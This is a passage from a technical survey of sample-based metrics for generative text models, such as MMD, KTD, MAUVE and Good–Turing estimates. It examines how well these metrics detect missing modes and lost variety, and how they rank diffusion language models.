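In one example, the four human responses are lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing the rope as a belt. The model's three responses are lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The first matches two human responses and the second matches one, so coverage is 3/4. The third matches none, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3.

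They computed the same scores for a separate set of human responses. This gives a realistic target, since even people don't cover everything that other people write. The table shows coverage for five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, released in 2024 and early 2025.

| Task | Other people | Models at temperature 0.3 | Models at temperature 1 | Best single result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
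| Uses for a rope | 0.889 | 0.208 | 0.495 | 0.622 |
| Ten different words | 0.894 | 0.220 | 0.552 | 0.666 |
| Fan fiction | 0.885 | 0.399 | 0.534 | 0.553 |

On average, 94% to 98% of the models' responses were close to something a person had written, compared with 90% to 93% for the second human set. The models' responses mostly resembled the more typical human ones. For the best model on each task, coverage was 0.62 to 0.75 times the human figure overall, but only 0.24 to 0.41 times for the 30% of human responses least like the others. Larger models had no consistent advantage.

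Sampling more doesn't seem to solve the problem. Yang and colleagues pooled the output of all five models at both temperatures, which gave them ten times as many responses as the human set. The pool still reached only 0.84 of human coverage for the rope, 0.89 for the words and 0.79 for fan fiction. The models also fell short with two other encoders and with every radius the researchers tried, though the gap varied a lot. With the most generous radius, the best models reached 0.86 to 0.93 of human coverage.

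Because the method marks each human text as covered or not, researchers can read the texts a model misses. They compared 1,085 fan fiction passages that the best model covered with 915 that it missed. Characters from the Harry Potter books appeared in 89% of the covered passages and 60% of the missed ones, while characters from outside the Harry Potter world appeared in 10% of the covered passages and 19% of the missed ones. The missed passages also had more sentence fragments and less dialogue.

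Some of this difference comes from the set-up. The models wrote complete short stories on request, while the human texts were passages from a fan fiction website, written for other fans. Fragments are more natural in such passages. The models also wrote fan fiction with top-p sampling at 0.9, which limits variety. The texts are more comparable in the rope task, where people and models both gave short answers to a similar question, and the gap there was even larger on average.

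A human response can also count as covered when the model has written something quite different, as the results for fan fiction show. Two people and two language models judged 600 pairs of neighbouring responses. For the rope, they found 77% of the covered human responses clearly similar to the nearest model response. For fan fiction, 52% of the covered passages clearly shared a theme with the nearest model story, 45% clearly shared characters or setting, and only 32% clearly shared events. The figures for the nearest human passages were somewhat higher, at 62%, 50% and 42%.

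## How much a missing mode changes a distance

It is tempting to conclude from a small distance that a model isn't missing anything. This conclusion needs four premises:

1. The representation separates the missing mode from the modes that replace it.
2. The distance changes noticeably when a mode with that share of the data disappears.
3. The samples contain enough texts from the mode.
4. The change is larger than the variation between samples.

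The first premise fails when the encoder discards or shrinks the relevant difference, as the section on representations described. The fourth depends on the data, so evaluators have to test it by experiment. In *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, for example, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026) removed half of a mode whose loss barely moved the average representation, and their tests rarely detected the removal with 780 samples per side. Evaluators can check the second and third premises largely by arithmetic.

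### The effect of the missing share

Let B be the distribution of texts in the missing mode, A the distribution of all other real texts, and ε the mode's share of the data. The model reproduces A perfectly and never writes anything from B:

P = (1 − ε)A + εB  Q = A

We assume that A and B have no texts in common. For example, top-p sampling of the toy data with p = 0.75 keeps AAA and BBB with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375 and drops CCC, so ε is 0.2.

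MMD compares average feature vectors. The average for P is (1 − ε)μ_A + εμ_B, so

μ_P − μ_Q = ε(μ_B − μ_A)

MMD²(P, Q) = ε² MMD²(A, B)

In the toy case with the exact-match kernel, MMD²(A, B) is 0.625² + 0.375² + 1² = 1.53, and multiplying by 0.2² gives an MMD²(P, Q) of 0.061. With a Gaussian kernel, similarities are between 0 and 1, so MMD²(A, B) is at most 2 and MMD²(P, Q) is at most 2ε².

The Wasserstein distance W₁ can also be written as the largest difference between the averages of a function f under P and under Q, where f may differ between two texts by at most the distance between them. For every such f, the difference is ε times the difference between its averages under B and A. Therefore

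W₁(P, Q) = ε W₁(A, B)

which gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the toy strings.

The reverse divergence, KL(Q||P), is again −ln(1 − ε), where 1 − ε is the share that the model keeps, because Q(x)/P(x) is 1/(1 − ε) for every text the model writes. The forward divergence, KL(P||Q), is again infinite, however small ε is.

The table shows the values for a missing mode that makes up 1% of the data. The MAUVE value assumes the usual scale, exact frequencies and a cluster that contains only the missing mode.

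| Measure | General value | Value for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ε | 0.01 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel | at most 2ε² | at most 0.0002 |
| W₁ | ε W₁(A, B) | 1% of the distance from A to B |
| Reverse KL | −ln (1 − ε) | 0.01 |
| Forward KL | ∞ | ∞ |
| MAUVE | about 1 − 12.5ε² | 0.9988 |

RePlaid, the best diffusion model in Jiang and colleagues' evaluation of November 2026, had a Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD) of 0.026. KTD estimates a squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel, so the bound in the table applies to it. If missing text were RePlaid's only fault, the model would have to miss at least 11% of the data to reach that KTD.

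Taking the square root of MMD² gives a distance proportional to ε, but this doesn't make the missing mode easier to detect, because the square root also rescales the noise and the model's other errors.

Those other errors can also hide the loss. Suppose they give a model a squared MMD of 0.026, and the model then loses the 1% mode. If the loss shifts the average features in a direction unrelated to the shift from the other errors, the score rises to at most 0.0262. If the two shifts are in similar directions, the score can rise by up to about 0.005. If they are in opposite directions, it can fall by up to about 0.005, so the model gets a better score despite losing a mode.

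Several small omissions are also harder to detect than one large one. If the data is spread over many topics and the kernel equals 1 for two texts on the same topic and 0 otherwise, losing one topic that makes up 10% of the data gives a squared MMD of about 0.01. Losing ten topics of 1% each gives about 0.001, although the total variation is 0.1 in both cases.

### Modes that never reach the sample

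A mode that makes up 0.1% of a distribution has a 36% chance (0.999^1,024) of being absent from a sample of 1,024 independent texts. This applies to the real sample as well as the generated one. If recipes are such a mode and the real sample contains none, its distance to the generated sample can't show that the model never writes them.

If a mode makes up a share q of the model's output, the probability that n texts contain none of it is (1 − q)^n. This probability is 5% when q ≈ 3/n. So if none of 1,024 texts contains the mode, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that its share is below about 0.3%.

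| Generated texts | Chance of missing a 0.1% mode | Upper limit on a mode's share after zero sightings |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 60% | 0.58% |
| 1,024 | 36% | 0.29% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 50,000 | practically zero | 0.006% |

These limits hold for one mode chosen before looking at the sample. If the data had 500 equally common topics, 1,024 texts from a perfect model would miss about 64 of them. Many topics can therefore be missing from a model's sample without any fault in the model.

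Comparing counts in the two samples helps to separate chance from real omissions. If the samples are the same size and a mode has the same share in P and Q, each text from that mode is equally likely to be real or generated. If ten texts from the mode appear in total, the probability that all are real is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If only one appears, the probability that it is real is 1/2, so a missing generated text is little evidence of an omission. With 1,024 texts per sample, a 1% mode typically contributes about ten real texts and a 0.1% mode about one, so only the loss of the 1% mode is detectable.

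### Estimating what a sample has not shown

There is a way to estimate how much probability belongs to kinds of text that a sample doesn't contain. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and largely credited Alan Turing, who had developed it during the war while working on the Enigma code, as *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) recounts. The Good–Turing estimate of this unseen mass is

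N₁/n

where n is the number of texts and N₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once. To see why this works, take one text out of the sample and treat it as a new draw. Its kind is new to the remaining texts exactly when it occurred once in the full sample. Repeating this for every text gives N₁ new kinds in n trials. If 41 topics occur exactly once in 1,024 texts, the topics not yet seen have a combined probability of about 4%.

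The estimate is useless for whole texts. Almost every text occurs only once, so N₁ is close to n and the estimate is close to 1. The next text will almost certainly be new, but this is true of real data, a good model, and a model that only changes the names and numbers in a single article. Even short phrases have this problem. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, applied the formula to OpenWebText and found that after ten million draws, the next sequence of three or more words still had a considerable chance of being new.

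The estimate becomes useful when evaluators group the texts, but it then depends on how they group them. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups items by how much their wording overlaps. With a fine grouping, nearly every item formed its own group and the estimate stayed near 1. Paraphrases also fell into separate groups, so the estimate is too high if the groups are meant to reflect meaning.

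Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, studied a version that needs no separate groups. The evaluator decides in advance which texts count as similar, then checks whether each text is similar to any of the others. If every text occurs once, the share of texts that are similar to another estimates the probability that a new text will resemble one already seen. Yi proved that the mean squared error is at most about 24/n, however much the neighbourhoods of similar texts overlap. This means a typical error of at most about 15 percentage points with 1,000 texts and 5 points with 10,000, though the actual error may be much smaller.

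None of these estimates can detect a missing mode from generated texts alone. As *NOVA* (2026) explains, applying Good–Turing to a model's output estimates the unseen mass, which is the total probability that the model produces outputs not yet in the sample, including invalid ones. The toy model that always writes AAA has an unseen mass of zero, which would look like complete coverage.

### The birthday test

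Repeated outputs can show that a model draws from a small collection. In a room of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Similarly, if a model were equally likely to produce any of N outputs, a sample of about 1.2√N outputs would contain a duplicate half the time.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, turned this into a test for image generators:

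1. Draw a sample of s images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to pick out the 20 closest pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new samples.

If samples of size s often contain duplicates, the generator can probably produce only around s² different images, or fewer. The test counts near-duplicates because generated images are almost never identical in every pixel. If the automatic measure misses some near-duplicates, the estimate of variety is too high.

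For two GANs trained on celebrity faces, samples of 400 contained duplicates at least half the time, which suggests that each model could generate at most about 160,000 different faces. The training set had more than 200,000 images. For a third model, ALI, samples had to reach 1,000 before duplicates were as frequent, which suggests about a million different faces. The duplicated faces differed from the nearest training images that Arora and Zhang could find, so the models lacked variety but had not simply memorised the data.

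They also tested a GAN on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one class at a time. Samples of 50 were enough to find duplicates among cars and frogs, while aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships required samples of 500. Testing all classes together wouldn't have shown which were the least varied.

Duplicates show that some outputs are too common, but not how many rare ones exist. Arora and Zhang give the example of a generator that produces one image 10% of the time and otherwise chooses among a huge number of images. A sample of 20 has a 61% chance of containing that image at least twice. Yet according to one of their theorems, frequent duplicates imply that a small set of images makes up nearly all the output, and examples like this contradict it.

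The birthday test, too, uses only generated samples, so a model that writes millions of different football reports and no recipes would pass it.

### How models treat rare sequences

These blind spots matter more if language models reproduce rare material less faithfully than common material. LeBrun and colleagues tested whether they do. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from OpenWebText and treated its output as an artificial language, which let them compute every sentence's true probability. They then trained other models on a million sentences from this language and compared the probabilities these models gave to 500,000 new sentences with the true ones.

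The models gave most of the new sentences too little probability. Some underestimation was inevitable, because its average on a log scale is the forward divergence, which is positive for any imperfect model. It is more informative that the error was larger for rarer sentences. Rare sentences tend to be long, so small errors at each word add up, but the error grew faster with length than this would explain.

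As the researchers increased the training data to as many as 30 million sentences, the error shrank and then levelled off. To find out where the lost probability had gone, they randomly swapped, deleted, inserted and replaced tokens in sentences. The model gave heavily damaged sentences too much probability. Samplers such as top-p remove some of this nonsense, but *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) cautions that it is very hard to tell which kinds of legitimate text they also exclude.

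A rare sentence can belong to a common mode, however, because almost every long text has a tiny probability, even on the most common topics. LeBrun and colleagues' results therefore don't show that language models neglect rare topics. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) provides even weaker evidence. It found that sentences with rarer words were less probable under all the base models it tested, but this would also be true of a perfect model.

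Comparing word counts in a model's output with those in real text provides more direct evidence. In *GRAFT*, Yang and Pan (2026) generated 1,000 texts with each of three sizes of ELF, a diffusion model that works with continuous vectors and turns them into words only at the last step. The table compares the largest version's output with new human text from the same source as its training data.

| How common the word is in English | Share of human text | Share of ELF's text | Ratio |
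|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 per million words | 87.85% | 91.79% | 1.04 |
| 1 to 10 per million | 8.12% | 5.82% | 0.72 |
| 0.1 to 1 per million | 2.51% | 0.80% | 0.32 |
| Less than 0.1 per million | 0.86% | 0.26% | 0.30 |
| Not in the word list | 0.66% | 1.35% | 2.05 |

ELF uses the rarest words at less than a third of the human rate, and a model one-sixth its size uses them at about the same rate as ELF. But this shortfall is only 0.6% of all words, so a distance between overall word frequencies would hardly reflect it.

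Yang and Pan argue that ELF favours common words because it averages over the possible words at each position instead of choosing one. In one test, they added noise to real texts, had the model remove it, and checked whether rare words survived. The smallest ELF model lost 7% of the rare words where the strongest competing word had a low probability, but 92% where that probability was highest.

Not all language models have this problem. GPT-2's rate of rare words ranged from nearly zero to 1.27 times the human rate, depending only on the decoding rule. In equal amounts of text, Jiang and colleagues counted an average of 42,590 different words in real web pages, 47,381 in an autoregressive model's output, and 17,034 in ELF's. Some of the autoregressive model's extra words may be misspellings or inventions, so a larger vocabulary isn't necessarily better.

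*When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) reports a similar result for language models that write graphs, such as molecular structures, as sequences. The missing probability was between 0.132 and 0.220 for rare patterns, but at most 0.008 for more common ones. Some rare patterns never appeared in the output. A finite sample from a perfect model would also omit some of them, so their absence alone doesn't prove that the models can't produce them.

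### Counting groups named in advance

The most direct remedy is to list the groups that matter and count how often each occurs in the real and generated samples. Jiang and colleagues recommend finalizing this list before the evaluation and recording an absent group as missing coverage rather than leaving it out of the analysis.

Counting also needs fewer texts than estimating an overall distance. The loss of a group becomes clear once the real sample contains about ten of its texts, so the required sample size grows in proportion to 1/ε. With a fixed kernel, the loss adds an amount proportional to ε² to an estimate of MMD², while the noise when P and Q are close is proportional to 1/n, so the required sample size grows in proportion to 1/ε². If a group is a tenth as common, counting needs ten times as many texts, while the MMD test needs about a hundred times as many.

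A person or program has to assign the texts to groups, and small errors can hide the absence of a rare group. Suppose recipes make up 0.1% of real texts and a model never writes any. If a classifier mistakes 1% of other texts for recipes, it will label 1.1% of the real sample and 1.0% of the generated one as recipes. Reading the texts it labeled as recipes would reveal the problem.

A bigger weakness is that the evaluator may not think of the right groups. Yang and colleagues designed their coverage score for open-ended writing partly because people can't list all the relevant differences in advance. One solution is to split the samples in half, form groups by reading the real texts in the first half that have no generated text nearby, and count those groups in the second half. The second count is a fair test because the groups don't depend on the texts being counted.

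Counts don't show whether a model covers the variety within a group. To measure that, the evaluator can compute a distance between the real and generated texts of that group alone. Suppose vegan recipes make up 1% of all texts but 20% of the recipes. If a model omits them, the resulting squared MMD is proportional to 0.01² in the full data and 0.2² among the recipes. If vegan recipes differ as much from the other recipes as from the other texts in the feature space, the effect is 400 times as large among the recipes.

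A group that makes up 5% of the data has only about 51 texts in a sample of 1,024, so the noise also rises. Generating more texts and keeping only those in the group solves this for the generated sample. Prompting the model for recipes takes less compute, but the texts it writes on request come from a different distribution.

### Held-out likelihood

If a model's exact likelihood is available, evaluators can measure very small probabilities without having to sample the text from the model. In principle, a single real recipe is enough to show that the model gives that text zero probability.

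In practice, models usually give a neglected mode a tiny probability instead of zero, and the average likelihood then barely changes. Suppose recipes make up 1% of the data, and a model writes them with a probability of one in a million but is otherwise perfect. The forward divergence is

KL(P||Q) = 0.99 ln (0.99/0.999999) + 0.01 ln (0.01/0.000001) ≈ 0.082

For texts of 1,024 tokens, this is 0.00008 nats per token. If a perfect model has a perplexity of 20, this model's is 20.002. Held-out likelihood does penalise missing modes, as Franca and Tong say, but the penalty can be far too small to see in a published perplexity.

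Evaluating the recipes separately helps. Each recipe's log-probability is 9.2 nats lower, which raises a whole-text perplexity of 20 to 20.18. Most of this loss occurs near the beginning, because the model can continue a recipe well once it has started one. If the first 20 tokens reveal that a text is a recipe, their perplexity rises by about 58%. An evaluator can look for such a rise by comparing two models on the openings of the same real texts, group by group.

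This works best for autoregressive models with pure sampling. With most diffusion models, the looseness of the likelihood bound may vary between groups.

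## Experiments that remove variety on purpose

The calculations in the previous section assume a model that is perfect apart from one missing mode. No trained model is like that, and nobody knows exactly what a trained model has lost. Researchers therefore take two samples of real texts, remove some variety from one, and measure how much the distance between them grows.

### Repeated texts and selected texts

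Jiang and colleagues did this with the first 128 tokens of texts from OpenWebText. In each of three runs on separate texts, they set aside 512 reference texts and a pool of 2,048 others, then built collections of 512 texts from the pool to stand in for model outputs. They made some collections by repeating a small number of texts, and another by keeping only the quarter of the pool that GPT-2-large predicted best.

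| Collection of 512 texts | Generative perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 different texts | 26.0 | 0.960 |
| 256 texts, each used twice | 25.9 | 0.887 |
| 64 texts, each used eight times | 25.7 | 0.057 |
| One predictable text, used 512 times | 2.5 | 0.004 |
| Easiest quarter of the pool | 13.4 | 0.934 |
| 512 different texts with doubled spaces | 14.3 | 0.073 |

MAUVE falls almost to zero for the 64 repeated texts, while generative perplexity hardly changes. But for the easiest quarter, MAUVE is only 0.026 lower than for the undamaged collection, and it varied by about 0.014 between the three runs. A model that wrote only texts from that quarter would have a total variation distance of 0.75 from the real data, because it would never write anything from the other three quarters.

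The clustering probably explains the difference. Eight copies of a text have the same vector, so k-means tends to give them a cluster of their own, which then contains few reference texts. When Jiang and colleagues varied the number of clusters in one of the three runs, the 64 repeated texts scored 0.680 with 16 clusters, 0.204 with 32 and 0.018 with 64, while the undamaged collection only fell from 0.995 to 0.931. The easiest quarter contains no copies, and its last hidden states apparently lie in much the same regions as the other texts'.

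At 32 clusters, the easiest quarter had a MAUVE score of 0.881 with averaged hidden states, compared with 0.958 with last states. Jiang and colleagues also kept the quarter of the pool most similar to one chosen text. This selection scored 0.956 with last states and 0.430 with averages. They had measured the similarity with averages, which favours averages in this comparison, but MAUVE with last states still failed to detect a very one-sided selection.

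A low MAUVE score does not necessarily mean that variety was lost. In the last row of the table, doubling the spaces removes no text, yet it lowers MAUVE about as far as reducing the collection to 64 texts. The figures apply only to samples of 512, since Franca and Tong found that MAUVE scores are comparable only when the number of texts is the same.

### What the Kernel Text Discrepancy detects

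Jiang and colleagues tested their distance, KTD, on five damaged collections, each containing 1,024 texts of 1,024 tokens. All five had better generative perplexity than real text.

| Collection of 1,024 texts | MAUVE | KTD |
|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| One text, copied | 0.004 | 1.020 |
| One article with different names and numbers | 0.004 | 0.939 |
| Texts that each repeat a passage | 0.052 | 0.246 |
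| Texts stitched together from unrelated, predictable passages | 0.826 | 0.043 |
| Mixture of repetitive and stitched texts | 0.639 | 0.029 |

KTD easily detects that all the outputs come from a single article, even though no two are identical. The mixture is more worrying because it contains no intact text, yet its KTD of 0.029 is close to the 0.026 of the diffusion model RePlaid.

The two kinds of damage in the mixture seem to partly cancel each other. In the version that Jiang and colleagues describe in detail, 40% of the texts are repetitive. If the other 60% were real, the square law from the previous section would give a KTD of about 0.4² × 0.246, or 0.039, assuming the repetitive texts are like those in the purely repetitive collection. If that assumption holds, replacing the real texts with stitched ones improved the score.

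KTD is also much less sensitive than MAUVE to a collapse onto a few dozen texts. Jiang and colleagues show that copying each of r texts until it appears d times raises the estimate by

(d − 1)(1 − k̄) / (dr − 1)

where k̄ is the average similarity between different texts. With 64 texts used eight times and a typical similarity of 0.135, this is 7 × 0.865 / 511, or about 0.012. The KTD of 64 real texts used once is zero on average, so a model that could write only those 64 texts would get about 0.012 and beat RePlaid. A count of near-duplicates would expose it immediately, and the benchmark includes one.

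### Removing a news topic

A model that drops a topic may still write thousands of different texts on other topics. Kornhardt and colleagues imitated this in the news experiment mentioned in the section on transport distances. They took a sample of world news and sport and replaced the sport articles with more world news in 16 steps, from 1% of them to all of them. In a separate series, they moved gradually to an equal mixture of four topics. The two samples they compared always had 5,000 articles each, with none in common, and they repeated everything with five random selections.

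SOL rose steadily in both series, which shows that it responds to smaller changes than the collapse experiments test. The first step lowers the share of sport only from 50% to 49.5%. The simpler distance between averaged hidden states was slightly less consistent when new topics appeared. Its rank correlation with the true order was 0.9995, the value that a single swap of neighbouring steps in one of the five selections would produce.

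However, the experiment is easier than evaluating a model. The researchers controlled the share of each topic, whereas in 5,000 articles from a model, the share of sport would typically be off by 0.7 percentage points by chance, which is more than the first step in the experiment. A distance can also put the samples in the correct order even if its increases are too small to notice without knowing that order in advance. And sport is half of the reference, so the experiment provides little evidence about a topic that makes up 1% of the data.

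Artificial tests often use modes that are large or few. One example is the ten-mode check by Räisä and colleagues, in which a coverage measure must fall by at least 0.1 to pass.

### Default kernels as statistical tests

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski measured how often two standard kernel distances, at their default settings, detect a known change at a realistic sample size. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), common for images, uses the cubic kernel (1 + x·y/d)³, where x·y is the dot product of two feature vectors and d is the number of features. The Kernel Audio Distance (KAD) uses a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is the median distance between samples.

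The data were 23,636 folk tunes in a text notation, 1,999 audio clips, and two collections of small photographs. In each run, the researchers drew two separate samples from the same collection. Each sample had 780 items, the size of the smallest genre in the music data. They changed the features of one sample, then compared the two with a permutation test at the 5% level. They usually did 20 runs, or 50 when the result was unclear.

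They made three basic changes to the cloud of feature vectors:

- A mean shift moves every point by the same amount in the same direction. The amount was 10% of the cloud's radius, which is the typical distance of a point from the centre.
- A contraction moves every point 10% of the way towards the centre, so the sample becomes less varied.
- A rotation turns the whole cloud slightly around its centre. The overall spread stays the same, but different features vary together. If long tunes also tend to be fast, for example, a rotation could weaken that link.

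The shift and the contraction have the same transport distance from the original, and the rotation is at least as far away. The table shows how often the tests detected each change in music and audio. It also includes a Gaussian kernel with a much narrower bandwidth and two mode drops described in the next part.

| Change | Default Gaussian kernel | Default cubic kernel | Narrow Gaussian kernel |
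|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Contraction | 100% | 0–15% | 100% (one audio encoder) |
| Rotation | 5–20% | 0–10% | 100% |
| Half a mode removed, mean restored | 5–8% | 0–6% | 10–68% |
| Half a mode removed, mean hardly moved | 0–14% | 0–14% | 0–14% |

Both default kernels reliably detect the shift but usually miss the rotation, even though the rotation separates the samples by at least as much in transport distance. On the images, they detected the rotation in at most 3 of 20 runs. In the units researchers publish, the rotation changed KID and KAD by less than one standard deviation of the variation between real samples, while the shift changed them by 9 to 29 standard deviations.

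This pattern arises because MMD depends only on the distances within each sample and between the two samples. A rotation changes no distance within the rotated sample and leaves the average squared distance between the samples unchanged, so MMD can detect it only through the spread of the distances between samples. A contraction shortens the distances within one sample. In many dimensions, where most pairs of points are about equally far apart, the default Gaussian kernel gives a squared MMD of about 0.0030 for the shift, 0.0015 for the contraction and nearly zero for the rotation.

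For the cubic kernel, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski give an exact formula:

MMD² = (3/d) ‖Δμ‖² + (3/d²) ‖ΔM₂‖² + (1/d³) ‖ΔM₃‖²

Here Δμ is the difference in means, and ΔM₂ and ΔM₃ are the differences in the average products of two and three features. A contraction or rotation does not change the mean but changes the other terms, so the true distance is positive. At 780 samples, noise usually hides this distance. This is a serious weakness in a measure of variety, because the cubic kernel mostly fails to detect that the sequences in a sample have become more alike.

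### Losing half a mode

To imitate a loss of coverage, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski grouped each collection into ten clusters and deleted half of the largest one, which under-weights a mode rather than removing it. The default kernels detected the loss, but only because it moved the average by about 4% to 6% of the cloud's radius. When they shifted the sample back so that the averages matched, the default kernels' detection rate was barely above their false-alarm rate.

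This correction is artificial, because no generator adjusts its average after dropping something. The researchers therefore also deleted half of whichever cluster moved the average least, by at most 1.6% of the radius. None of the methods they tried detected this loss reliably:

- The four kernel tests detected it in 0% to 14% of runs. One of them was MMDAgg, which combines many kernels and bandwidths. In the same experiments, unaltered samples set off 0% to 10% false alarms.
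- A test based on the Fréchet distance detected it in 5% to 20% of runs.
- A test based on precision, recall, density and coverage detected it in 0% to 10% of runs, and none of the four measures changed by more than 0.05.

The loss of a mode is therefore especially hard to notice when the mode's average lies near the average of all the data. In text, such a mode could be a topic that shares its vocabulary and style with many others.

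In another experiment, the researchers pulled every point towards the centre of its own cluster, so each cluster kept its share of the points but became less varied. This doesn't move the average either, but every kernel test except the cubic one detected it in at least 19 of 20 runs, and recall on one of the image collections fell from 0.85 to 0.13. A small loss of variety in every part of the data is much easier to detect than the loss of half of one part, because it affects all 780 points instead of a few dozen.

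#### Duplicates can spoil the experiment

After deleting part of a cluster, researchers have to refill the sample. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski first redrew from the remaining points, which made 8% to 10% of the sample duplicates. MMDAgg and the narrow kernel then detected the loss in every run, but they also detected the duplicates in every run where no mode had lost points.

When fresh points from a reserve replaced the duplicates, MMDAgg detected the mean-matched loss in 48% of runs for the folk tunes, and in 0% or 100% for the audio clips, depending on the encoder. The duplicates had made the tests look far more sensitive to lost modes than they were. The same problem affects the experiment with 64 texts used eight times each. Its low MAUVE score shows that MAUVE detects repetition, but does not show how MAUVE would rate a model that keeps writing new variations on 64 themes.

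Copies of reference points can also make a sample look better. Replacing 10% of one sample with points from the reference reduced the distance measured with the narrow kernel by 6 to 8 standard deviations. A model that had memorised part of the reference would get the same benefit.

### Bandwidth and sample size

The narrow kernel in the table has a squared bandwidth of 0.05 times the median squared distance. It detects rotations because it responds mainly to pairs of unusually close points, and a rotation changes how many such pairs the two samples form. But a bandwidth can also be too narrow. When the squared bandwidth was 0.01 times the median squared distance, the test missed even the mean shift in at least 16 of 20 runs.

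KTD sets its bandwidth to half the median distance, which is 0.25 on this scale. For the folk tunes, the test detected the rotation in 15 of 20 runs at 0.2 and in 5 of 20 at 0.5. Texts have different features, so these rates don't apply to them directly, but they suggest that KTD's bandwidth is better for detecting such changes than KAD's default, though still wider than ideal.

No single bandwidth works well in every case. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the best Gaussian kernel detected the rotation in only 26 of 50 runs. A kernel based on the sum of absolute differences between features detected it in all 20 runs. MMDAgg avoids having to choose a kernel but takes about 16 times as long to compute.

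The choice of kernel can change which model ranks higher. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski compared two audio generators, MusicGen and Stable Audio, with real clips. Using features from the VGGish encoder, they found Stable Audio closer to the real clips in 19 of 20 comparisons with the default Gaussian kernel. With the narrow kernel, MusicGen was closer in all 20, and the data don't show which ranking is right.

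More samples can make up for a poor bandwidth. These are the results for the rotation on the photographs from CIFAR-10:

| Samples per side | Default Gaussian kernel | Default cubic kernel | Narrow Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| 2,500 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 10,000 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

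The experiment doesn't include the mode drops, so it's unclear how many samples would reveal the least noticeable drop. A Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so it would detect that drop with enough samples.

### Do trained models lose variety in these ways?

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski state that their changes are not models of specific generator failures. Some of the changes still resemble real failures. The contraction lowers the total variance of the features by 19%. When the researchers lowered the sampling temperature of a small music model from 1 to 0.5, the variance fell from 100% to 84% of its value in the training data. The true loss was probably larger, because at low temperature some tunes repeated themselves without ending and were not measured. FolkRNN, an older music model with a known lack of variety, reached only 59%, which is equivalent to pulling every tune 23% of the way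 towards the centre.

Temperature experiments on text are harder to interpret. When Kornhardt and colleagues lowered the temperature of a masked diffusion model from 1 to 0.7, its generative perplexity improved from 16.9 to 3.2, while SOL rose from 18.9 to 57.6. But within-text entropy also fell from 5.34 to 3.49 nats, as individual texts became highly repetitive, so the rise in SOL doesn't show how much variety the model lost across texts.

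Word counts suggest that trained models often leave a little out of nearly every text. Jiang and colleagues compared 1,024 texts from each of several models with 1,024 real ones. The first column of figures shows the share of distinct words in the real sample that the model also used.

| Source | Real vocabulary covered | Proper nouns | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | – | 10.9% | 7.5% |
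| Autoregressive model | 54% | 11.2% | 7.5% |
| MDLM | 40% | 6.4% | 12.1% |
| FLM | 32% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| ELF | 20% | 12.9% | 6.5% |
| RePlaid (random sampler) | 41% | 14.5% | 7.0% |

Another sample of real texts would also miss many of the words, so the vocabulary figures need a baseline. Every diffusion model in the study covered less of the vocabulary than the autoregressive model, which serves as that baseline. MDLM and FLM use only about half as many names as real text and far more pronouns. RePlaid uses too many names and draws them from too small a vocabulary. These differences don't look like the effect of deleting one topic and leaving all other texts intact.

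Such widespread differences are easy to detect. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski ran kernel tests on ten real comparisons, most of them between a model and real data, and every test detected nearly all the differences with 780 samples. In the four comparisons for which they also give published units, KID and KAD were 48 to 744 standard deviations above the variation between real samples. The mean-matched loss of half a mode had changed them by less than one standard deviation, so a model could have a loss of that size without a visible change in its score.

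Tests on altered real data give too optimistic a picture of what a distance can detect, because the removed mode is the only difference. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski recommend that every published kernel distance come with its sample size and a list of the changes it can detect at that size. For a more realistic check, an evaluator could remove a group from a model's output instead, such as all the recipes in 5,000 generated texts, and replace it with new texts on other subjects rather than copies. If the distance to real text changes no more than it does between two ordinary samples from the model, the distance can't show whether the model writes recipes.

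## Rankings of diffusion language models

Developers of diffusion language models rely heavily on sample-based distances because most of their models don't provide an exact likelihood. In autumn 2026, three groups used such distances to rank published models trained on OpenWebText, many about the size of the smallest GPT-2. The rankings agree on the best and worst of the models they share but differ on several in between, sometimes because the groups tested very different texts under the same model name.

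### Three benchmarks

Franca and Tong generated 1,024 texts with each of twelve trained models, using the developers' own code and recommended settings. The models took between 32 and 1,024 steps. Six measures compared these texts with one fixed set of 1,024 real ones:

- MAUVE and a Fréchet distance, both with GPT-2-large features
- the Gradient Moment, with GPT-2
- an energy distance on handcrafted features of entities and discourse
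- a kernel distance on short substrings
- their own compression-based divergence

They ranked the twelve models and their four training-free samplers on each measure, then averaged the six ranks.

Kornhardt and colleagues ranked many models, with several samplers, by their transport distance, SOL. They used Dream-7B as the encoder and compared 5,000 generated texts with 5,000 real ones each time. Jiang and colleagues ranked eight models by Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD), using GPT-2-large as the encoder and a budget of 1,024 steps for every model.

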